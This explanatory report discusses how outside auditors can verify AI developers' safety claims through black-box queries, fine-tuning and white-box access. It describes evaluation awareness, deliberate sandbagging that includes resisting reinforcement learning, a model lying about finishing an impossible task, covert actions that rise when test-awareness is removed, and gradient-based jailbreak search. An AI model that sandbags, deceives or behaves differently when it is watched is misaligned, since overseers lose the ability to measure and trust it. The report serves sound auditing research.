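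Whether the verifier's account is exempt from bans also affects the result. OpenAI reviews accounts that trigger its cybersecurity monitors and can ban them, which limits how many attempts a real attacker gets. A verifier with an exempt account can test the model and filters thoroughly but will overstate how easy an attack is. A verifier without the exemption may be banned before finishing the test.

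### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading models relied on queries and limited documentation. The paper's central point is that black-box methods "can only show the existence of failures", and that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 299-query result, for example, depends on the assumption of random draws from a fixed set.

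Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms through her own company, replied a month later on her blog, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She rejected each of the paper's five limitations of black-box access.

A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which test sets missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). O'Neil answered that she instead collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people. That works well for an algorithm that has already scored thousands of patients, but no such record exists for an unreleased model or for a kind of attack that has never happened.

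**Separate parts.** Someone who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. O'Neil agreed, but said that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out where. The final output is enough to check commitment C, which covers the safeguards as a whole, but it hides how close they came to failing. In tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, experts got the model itself to give answers it should have refused, and a separate classifier caught the serious cases. In those cases, an outsider would have seen only that the system blocked the answer.

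Test results can mislead because they depend on which questions are chosen, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. O'Neil replied that the reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. Whether she is right depends on how well the tests predict later behaviour. The historical records she uses are samples of real behaviour, so they predict it fairly well, but answers from a model that can recognise a test may not predict how it behaves afterwards.

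**Explanations and repairs.** Casper and colleagues also object that black-box methods explain a system's decisions unreliably and give developers little help in fixing faults. O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and warns that auditors paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. For commitment C, O'Neil has the better argument, since the verifier only has to find out how often the safeguards fail. But for commitment B, if a model does badly on a biology test, the verifier needs to know why.

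Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different claims and systems in mind. O'Neil wants to know whether an algorithm with a track record treats known groups of people unfairly. Casper and colleagues also worry about rare failures and hidden abilities in general-purpose models. O'Neil's method also requires more than queries, because a company or regulator has to hand over the historical data. Casper and colleagues would probably count getting that data as outside-the-box access.

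OpenAI already does something close to what she recommends. It takes past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the last reply and estimates how often the replies break its rules. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy. A verifier could ask for such a sample to make its test of commitment C more realistic. But OpenAI warns that the estimates can be significantly biased. Ordinary traffic is also likely to contain very few serious attempts to build a weapon.

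Both sides have a professional interest in the outcome. O'Neil sells black-box audits. Three of the 21 authors on the Casper paper worked at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception and would benefit from deeper access. Developers also have an interest. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

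*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* took a middle position in October 2024, proposing black-box access as the minimum for any audit and leaving open when an auditor needs more. It expressed confidence in black-box results because they are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that is no longer safe to assume.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. It may refuse more often in a test of safeguards than it would for a customer, or deliberately underperform in a test of ability (sandbagging), and either would make it look safer than it is.

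Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5. In 22.1% of samples, the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. One test gave the model an incentive to score below 50%, to see whether it would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It scored 99.6%, but it showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of those samples, sometimes calling it a "sandbagging/deception eval". It showed no such signs in samples without the incentive. The high score may mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or only that it does not sandbag when it suspects that testers are looking for it.

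Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Evaluation awareness is no reason to discount this result, because a model that hides bad behaviour when it recognises a test would lie less often in testing than in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on how suspecting a test affects the behavior of OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as hiding important information from the user, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers could show this substantial effect only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which black-box access does not allow.

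A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic checked the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs of this. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's findings, reports that 6.5% of the model's turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. A verifier who saw only outputs would have missed most of these cases. About 29% of the test transcripts contained some sign of awareness in the activations. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported significant rates of awareness for Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

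This weakens the calculation for commitment C. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the verifier's queries as tests and always refuses them. Only the remaining queries measure its normal behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If *a* is 22%, 299 queries with no failures support a failure rate under 1.3% instead of 1%. If *a* is 52%, they support only a rate under 2.1%, and if the model recognises every query, they give no bound. Apollo's percentages come from tests for deception, so the figure for harmful requests could be higher or lower. The verifier cannot correct the bound without knowing that figure.

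Sandbagging is a more direct threat to commitment B, and it may leave no visible trace. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on tests without being detected. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, which outside testers often cannot see. This result is not evidence that the model sandbags without being told to, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

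The same release shows how hard a clean score has become to interpret. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that they could not rule out that Astra was faking good behaviour, and added that it could pass many of OpenAI's safety tests even if it was not faking. No clean result can rule out faking, so this doubt alone is not evidence that Astra is doing it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

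Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It asks for access that includes the model's raw reasoning and internal activations. It published this argument with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and both would gain if developers granted that access. The conclusion is reasonable for tests of deception but too sweeping for commitment C. A separate filter blocks a dangerous request whether or not the model suspects a test, so a verifier can still learn a lot about the filter from queries alone.

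Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. To check GPT-5.5 for misbehaviour, OpenAI replayed real coding sessions from inside the company and simulated the responses of outside tools. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real session from a pair, that model was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 may have been better at spotting the difference. An outside verifier would need the developer's records to build a test like this.

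### Short tests and the safeguards of GPT-5.5

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before its release. It tested two unfinished versions that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on that model. OpenAI had switched off the biological filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so often that the results of one test were hard to interpret. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, so it remained uncertain how well they would prevent this.

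A verifier can check whether refusals could explain a low score by also calculating the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. OpenAI reports both scores on one of its own biology tests. If both are below the threshold, refusals cannot be the reason the model fell short. If only the ordinary score is below, the verifier needs a version of the model that refuses less, such as the ones OpenAI gave to the British and American government testers.

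After the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak those campaigns had found.

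In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he accepted that the new safeguards might well be robust. OpenAI's evidence shows that it fixed the jailbreaks its testers had found, but not how long a skilled team would need to find another, which the institute had measured the first time.

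To solve this problem, the institute needed a working copy of the final system and a few more days. Access to the model's internals would not have solved it. A developer that wants to prove commitment C could promise the working copy and the extra time in its plan, and agree not to release the model until the verifier has repeated its attack.

### Which model is answering

The verifier also has to know that the system it tested is the one that customers use. Most research on this question concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models and can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. A frontier developer might instead want to show the verifier a more cautious version than the public gets. It could also provide the wrong version by mistake.

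It is hard to tell from outputs which model produced them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by compressed versions of those models. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. A statistical comparison of outputs did no better than chance when the provider substituted another version on only 20% of queries. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

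*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a better method that still uses only text. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two older methods never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. But the method failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and a verifier would need to tell such versions apart. The method also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outside verifiers of closed models do not normally have.

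Detecting that a model has changed is easier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested a monitor that checked a self-hosted model's outputs every hour through five deliberate changes. The monitor detected each change at the next check, except for a small adjustment to the randomness of the outputs, which took 18 checks.

Grey-box access makes the method more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment in the reply. This was enough to detect a single step of further training, for about $0.14 a year per service. Over more than four months, they followed 189 services and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities.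 The researchers point out that regulators who assess a model once tend to assume the provider will keep serving it.

A verifier could use this approach to check whether customers get the model it tested. It would record a fingerprint of the model during the official test, then send the same queries from ordinary paid accounts that the developer cannot connect to it. A close match would support the claim that the two are the same. A mismatch would justify asking for the deployment logs, though new filters, instructions or hardware can also cause one. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that this kind of tracking can reveal a change from the starting point but does not establish which model was there at the start. The verifier would still need the developer's records to show that the version it tested was the one named in the plan's paperwork.

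Some products mix models by design. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent test, most of them science questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is the right one for commitment C because it describes what customers get. For commitment B, it could badly understate what Fable 5 can do, since dangerous questions are the most likely to reach the older model.

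A developer determined to mislead could still recognise the verifier's queries and answer them with a different model. Cai and colleagues found no software method that reliably prevents this. They consider attestation, in which the hardware certifies which code and model it is running, the most robust remedy. Attestation works only if the developer agrees to set it up.

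## Fine-tuned versions and versions without safeguards

Even a verifier that is certain it has the released model may have the wrong one for checking commitment B, the promise that a model is below a biological threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, did on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

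When a released model refuses test questions, its score doesn't show whether it could have answered them correctly. Suppose it refuses 80% of a test and scores 6%. It was right on 30% of the questions it answered, but it may do much better or worse on the ones it refused, which are probably the most dangerous. Had it answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 6%, if it got all of those wrong, to 86%, if it got them all right. To tell whether the model reaches a threshold of 40%, the verifier needs a version that doesn't refuse.

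### Helpful-only models

The developer can supply a helpful-only model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI makes such models for its own tests. Switching off the filters around a released model does not stop the refusals it learned in training, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators need a helpful-only model alongside the safeguarded one. With both, a verifier can see how much ability the safeguards hold back. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside biology and cybersecurity testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice compared with an expert.

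A helpful-only model differs from the one customers use, and the training that removes refusals can damage its abilities. Wallace and colleagues nearly eliminated gpt-oss's refusals while keeping its scores on difficult science questions. In another experiment, described below, the same kind of training also ended refusals but lowered scores on most tests. A verifier can look for damage by giving both versions harmless science questions that neither refuses. If the helpful-only model does clearly worse, its score on the dangerous questions is probably too low.

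The two versions may also come from different stages of training. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss experiments on a near-final version, which it considered similar in ability to the released one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. The verifier needs the training records to determine which version the developer made the helpful-only model from, because tests of that model cannot show this.

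### Fine-tuning by the verifier

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, but it can still sandbag, which means deliberately answering badly. With fine-tuning access, the verifier can try to remove both behaviours. It sends training examples to the developer, whose servers adjust a copy of the model to make it more likely to give similar answers. The verifier then queries the altered copy, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box access and fine-tuning as grey-box access. They specify that the fine-tuning should be unfiltered. A service that rejected dangerous training examples could block the test that commitment B requires.

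A little training can reveal a lot about a model because it mostly changes how the model uses knowledge it already contains. For example, if a model's score on a whole virology test rises sharply after training on one worked answer, most of the knowledge must have been there before, because one answer contains too little virology to explain the rise.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the question contained a password. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming. After 160 person-hours working with transcripts, prompts and the models' activations, it judged one of the five correctly. It then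 got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly.

Two out of five is a poor result, but the training worked well. The team trained each model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model. This fully restored the hidden ability of one underperformer that the team had previously missed. The other underperformed only on a hacking test that required tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for it. When the researchers tried that training after the contest, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

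An honest model also improved after fine-tuning, by 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it of hiding its ability. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring a model's ability than for proving that the model hid it. Commitment B depends only on ability, so the verifier does not need to know whether the model was hiding anything.

The measurement can be too high, however. On the hacking test, the password had unlocked only 13 points, while training added 35. At noughts and crosses, most of the models, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100% after training because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. A verifier should score the model on questions it was not trained on, and run the same training on a model known to be honest to see how much improvement to expect.

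The training examples also have to be close to the dangerous task. Training on other subjects barely improved the model that underperformed only at hacking. Training both underperforming models to stop refusing did not restore their abilities either, and it lowered scores on most tests. A verifier who suspects sandbagging in biology may therefore need expert answers to dangerous biology questions, which are themselves hazardous.

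### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning does not require expert answers. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average. But if every attempt is equally bad, none scores above average and the model learns nothing. A model could therefore keep an ability hidden by never using it during training.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. One model passed about 65% of its coding tests normally, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not raise the score of the more strongly trained version. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from a smaller model's good answers, restored its full ability in about 100 steps. On a biology test with a search tool, reinforcement learning made a similar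 model's answers worse, but ten steps of supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 80% to 98%.

In earlier experiments, from 2024, reinforcement learning mostly recovered hidden abilities. Those models had learned to imitate a weaker model, whereas the models Jang and colleagues studied reasoned about how to fail. A model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Supervised fine-tuning is more reliable, but it requires complete correct answers to train on, and Jang and colleagues caution that these may not be available for the abilities that matter most.

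A verifier with access to activations can also try to recover hidden performance by editing them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, did this on eleven underperforming models without changing their weights. They recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. The method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which are easy to get with the password but harder for a verifier who doesn't know it. It failed on a model with a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing on every run.

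Researchers deliberately built all of these underperforming models. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to unlock than one locked with a password. A verifier can test its fine-tuning method on a known case by asking the developer to suppress a harmless skill in a copy of the model, then checking whether fine-tuning restores it. A low score on the dangerous skill means little if the method fails this test. Passing gives the verifier some reason to trust the score, though a different kind of suppression might still defeat the method.

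### What a thief could do with the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they stole them or the developer published them, can train away the model's refusals. A verifier can estimate the danger by altering the model as an attacker would.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist data. The data included laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find.

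The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI compared it with o3, an earlier model that the company had judged below the "High" threshold in its plan. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others.

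Training the model for hacking achieved little. The original model had no refusals to remove on the hacking tests, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from this work that even the altered model had not reached High capability in either area.

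That conclusion depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. If o3 was above the threshold, the altered model's lower score proves much less. The conclusion also depends on how well OpenAI trained the altered model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools basic, and that further training on the biological texts OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable.

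Charnock and colleagues write that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. The result is strictly still a lower bound, because a better method might draw out more. It is useful in practice because a thief with less data, skill and computing power than the testers will probably not do better than they did. It is much weaker evidence about what a government with more of all three could do. METR, which reviewed the study, noted that nobody had asked it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

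### Reviewing a developer's own fine-tuning

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiment, saying that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. METR received an early draft of the study, a detailed account of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, after similar training (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

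Some of METR's suggestions improved the experiment. METR asked for further checks on the test with errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. METR also suggested training on data more like that test. Reviewers who see only documents can therefore find reasons to think that fine-tuning was too weak, but they cannot determine how much more ability a stronger attempt would have found.

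METR learned less about the threshold. It asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. So METR could assess how well OpenAI had drawn out the model's abilities, but could not check the result against the threshold, and commitment B requires both.

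OpenAI's case for a review is sound for experiments this large. But the training that worked in the contest used one correct answer per test, which an outside verifier could manage. A sensible split would be for the verifier to run small fine-tuning experiments itself, through an interface, and review the developer's large ones.

### Which version the threshold covers

A developer can object that fine-tuning measures a model nobody ships. Customers of a closed model use it behind filters and usually cannot alter it, so a score from an altered copy exaggerates what they can get. Whether that matters depends on how the plan words its threshold. The invented developer could have written commitment B in any of these ways:

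| Wording of the threshold | Version to test |
|---|---|
| Customers cannot get substantial help with a biological weapon from our product | The released model, with its filters and account checks |
| The model is not able to give a novice substantial help | A helpful-only model, with light fine-tuning to rule out hidden ability |
| Nobody who obtained the weights could get substantial help from them | A copy fine-tuned with the resources of the expected attacker |

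OpenAI's High threshold refers to models "able to provide meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". This describes an ability, so a model should not fall below the threshold merely because it refuses harmful requests. Novices could not run a million-dollar training programme, but with open weights they would not need to, because other people have already published uncensored versions of many open models. For a closed model with well-protected weights, testing a helpful-only version fits OpenAI's wording better than testing a heavily fine-tuned one. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable in those cases.

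The objection also assumes that only customers of the released product matter. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public while continuing to provide Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, to trusted organisations. A developer's own staff may also use a model before its release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". For this reason, some evaluators want to test models during training.

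A verifier with the right version still has to measure how much the model helps people. The most direct way is an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic currently runs such trials with experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. It adds that a dip in the results for Claude Opus 4.6 may reflect the model recognising the trial rather than being less capable.

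A developer can avoid much of this argument by assuming that its model has crossed the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and decided that the model required the stronger safeguards. A verifier then has to check those safeguards on the system that customers use. Testing a helpful-only or fine-tuned model is no substitute, because such a model lacks some or all of the safeguards. Nor can a verifier learn from such a model whether staff ran the listed tests or whether the officer reviewed the risk.

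### How often outsiders get these versions

Outside evaluators sometimes receive a helpful-only model but rarely, as far as published information shows, permission to fine-tune. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what eight companies had disclosed about tests of their leading models by November 2025:

| Company | Deepest access given to outside testers |
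|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Helpful-only model, or a base model without safety training |
| Google DeepMind | Released model with filters off |
| Anthropic | Early versions through an interface; does not say whether any were helpful-only |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No information |

None of the table's entries mentions fine-tuning. Much of the information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey, and xAI did not name its testers, so nobody can ask them what they received. The table lists the deepest access each company gives, which not every tester gets. OpenAI writes that it provides models intended for the public by default and offers helpful-only models when an evaluation requires them. SecureBio did not get a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5.

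Readers of a safety report often cannot tell which of these versions third-party evaluators tested. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to summarise how far such evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could meet that requirement by naming the evaluators and describing their work, without saying whether safeguards limited the tested model's answers.

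## Access to the model's internals and training history

Fine-tuning shows a verifier what an altered copy of a model can do, while white-box access lets the verifier study the original as it produces an answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes thousands of numbers, called activations, to the next for every word fragment. Activations can contain information that does not appear in the answer, such as whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

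### Probes, steering and gradients

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It gives each reply a score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The verifier collects activations from replies it has labelled, for example as honest or dishonest, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the two groups get different scores. It can then score new replies. The verifier needs the activations but not the model's own weights, so the developer can run the model and hand over the activations.

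A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so a verifier who doesn't know what to look for can use other tools. A sparse autoencoder represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can interpret many of these features, such as one for government regulation. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary words.

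The verifier can also change the activations, which researchers call steering. It runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as whether they look like a test or real work, and averages the differences between their activations to get a direction, *v*. Replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *αv* amplifies the feature if *α* is positive and suppresses it if *α* is negative. If a model behaves worse once the verifier has suppressed its representation of being tested, some of its earlier good behaviour was probably a response to the test.

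Gradients help a verifier search for inputs that make the model fail. A gradient shows how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. To look for a jailbreak, the verifier takes a harmful request that the model refuses and measures how probable a helpful answer is. The gradient suggests which changes of wording would raise that probability most. The verifier tries the best candidates, keeps the most successful one and repeats the process. A verifier who sees only refusals can't tell which changes make a helpful answer more likely. To calculate gradients, the verifier needs the weights or an interface that does the calculation.

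A jailbreak found this way proves that the model can fail, but not how often. A separate filter may still block the answer, so the verifier has to try the jailbreak on the full product before counting it against commitment C, the limit on safeguard failures. For the invented developer, white-box methods matter most for commitment B, the biological threshold, where the verifier needs to know why a model did badly on a test.

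### The argument from evaluation awareness

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that white-box access is necessary because models are getting better at recognising tests. A model's written reasoning reveals only part of this awareness. Anthropic examined a model's activations with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. These sentences showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never stated that it suspected a test.

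Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters only if this changes its behaviour. Anthropic checked this by suppressing the internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outsider who could only query the models could not have run this experiment.

Besides raw reasoning and activations, Apollo Research asks for fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has built a way to suppress the model's evaluation awareness, Apollo wants outside testers to get a version that includes it. More generally, it wants outside testers to have the access that the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

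Apollo's demand for equal access is the most persuasive part of its argument, because the developer has already built the tools and found them useful. Apollo is less convincing when it argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the UK AI Security Institute's game on sandbagging, cite earlier research in which training taught models to evade detectors that read activations, and they banned this tactic in their own game. A developer who uses a probe to decide what to train away may therefore make that probe useless as evidence. The verifier should keep its own probes private and ask whether the developer trained the model against similar ones.

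### Three simulated audits

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much a verifier gains from each extra degree of access, which Apollo does not measure. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes, here small neural networks, to carry out three simulated audits. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. The lowest level of access was the model's final output. The next added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels added hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output.

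One audit estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0] |

The researchers trained 1,650 small five-input classifiers to have different gaps, where the gap is the difference between two averages of a classifier's outputs. A probe estimated the gap using between 4 and 100 queries. Among the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain the information the audit needs, because the gap is calculated from them.

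Another audit tested whether a verifier could catch a developer falsifying answers. When the verifier sent a query, the developer ran the classifier on a similar input instead and reported that result. The developer chose the substitute to reverse the prediction while keeping the classifier's confidence about the same. Probes given only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they used. Access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is next to the input, so it probably retains traces of what the classifier processed.

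Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.7, though that average includes very small probes and samples. The simulated developer was also easier to detect than a real one might be, because it passed on genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers of activations would be harder than faking one output, but they did not test this.

The last audit looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it judged correctly without the instruction. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

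With 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden-layer activations, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest reply 90% of the time. With only 100 transcripts but activations from one hidden layer, the AUROC was 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The probe needed only the average of a layer's activations over each reply, compressed to 256 numbers.

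Full access added far more for Mistral than for Google's Gemma, because probes using only the text of the replies reached 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. A regulator who based a minimum level of access on one model could require too little or too much for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one new kind of lie, in which a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More training data often slightly worsened results on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive.

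To train a probe, a verifier needs lies that it can label with confidence, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct the model to lie. But the verifier is worried about lies the model tells without being instructed to. The 0.67 result is therefore a better guide than the 0.98 result to what a verifier should expect in a frontier audit, although neither comes from a frontier model.

Even a good probe produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies along with 4,995 honest replies, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A verifier could still use the probe to choose about 5,000 transcripts to read, but a flag alone would be very weak evidence of a lie.

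The small classifiers had no dangerous abilities to hide and could not recognise a test, and none of the three audits measured a hidden ability. The exact numbers are therefore unlikely to carry over to a frontier model, though the reasons behind them may. Like the fairness gap, Commitment C is a rate calculated from outputs, so its verifier should gain more from extra queries than from access to hidden layers. A claim that a model is not concealing something is closer to the lie-detection task.

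Goyal and colleagues also think a developer that refuses deep access could bargain by offering more data or computing power instead. That could work for commitment C. In the test for lies, however, 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the lack of access to the hidden layer.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden fault in a model and another tries to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can measure which kinds of access help auditors find it.

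In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams looked for a hidden fault in a model. The model had been given the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring that guides its training. Three of the four teams found the fault, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries did not. This is good evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each contributed, because the successful team had both.

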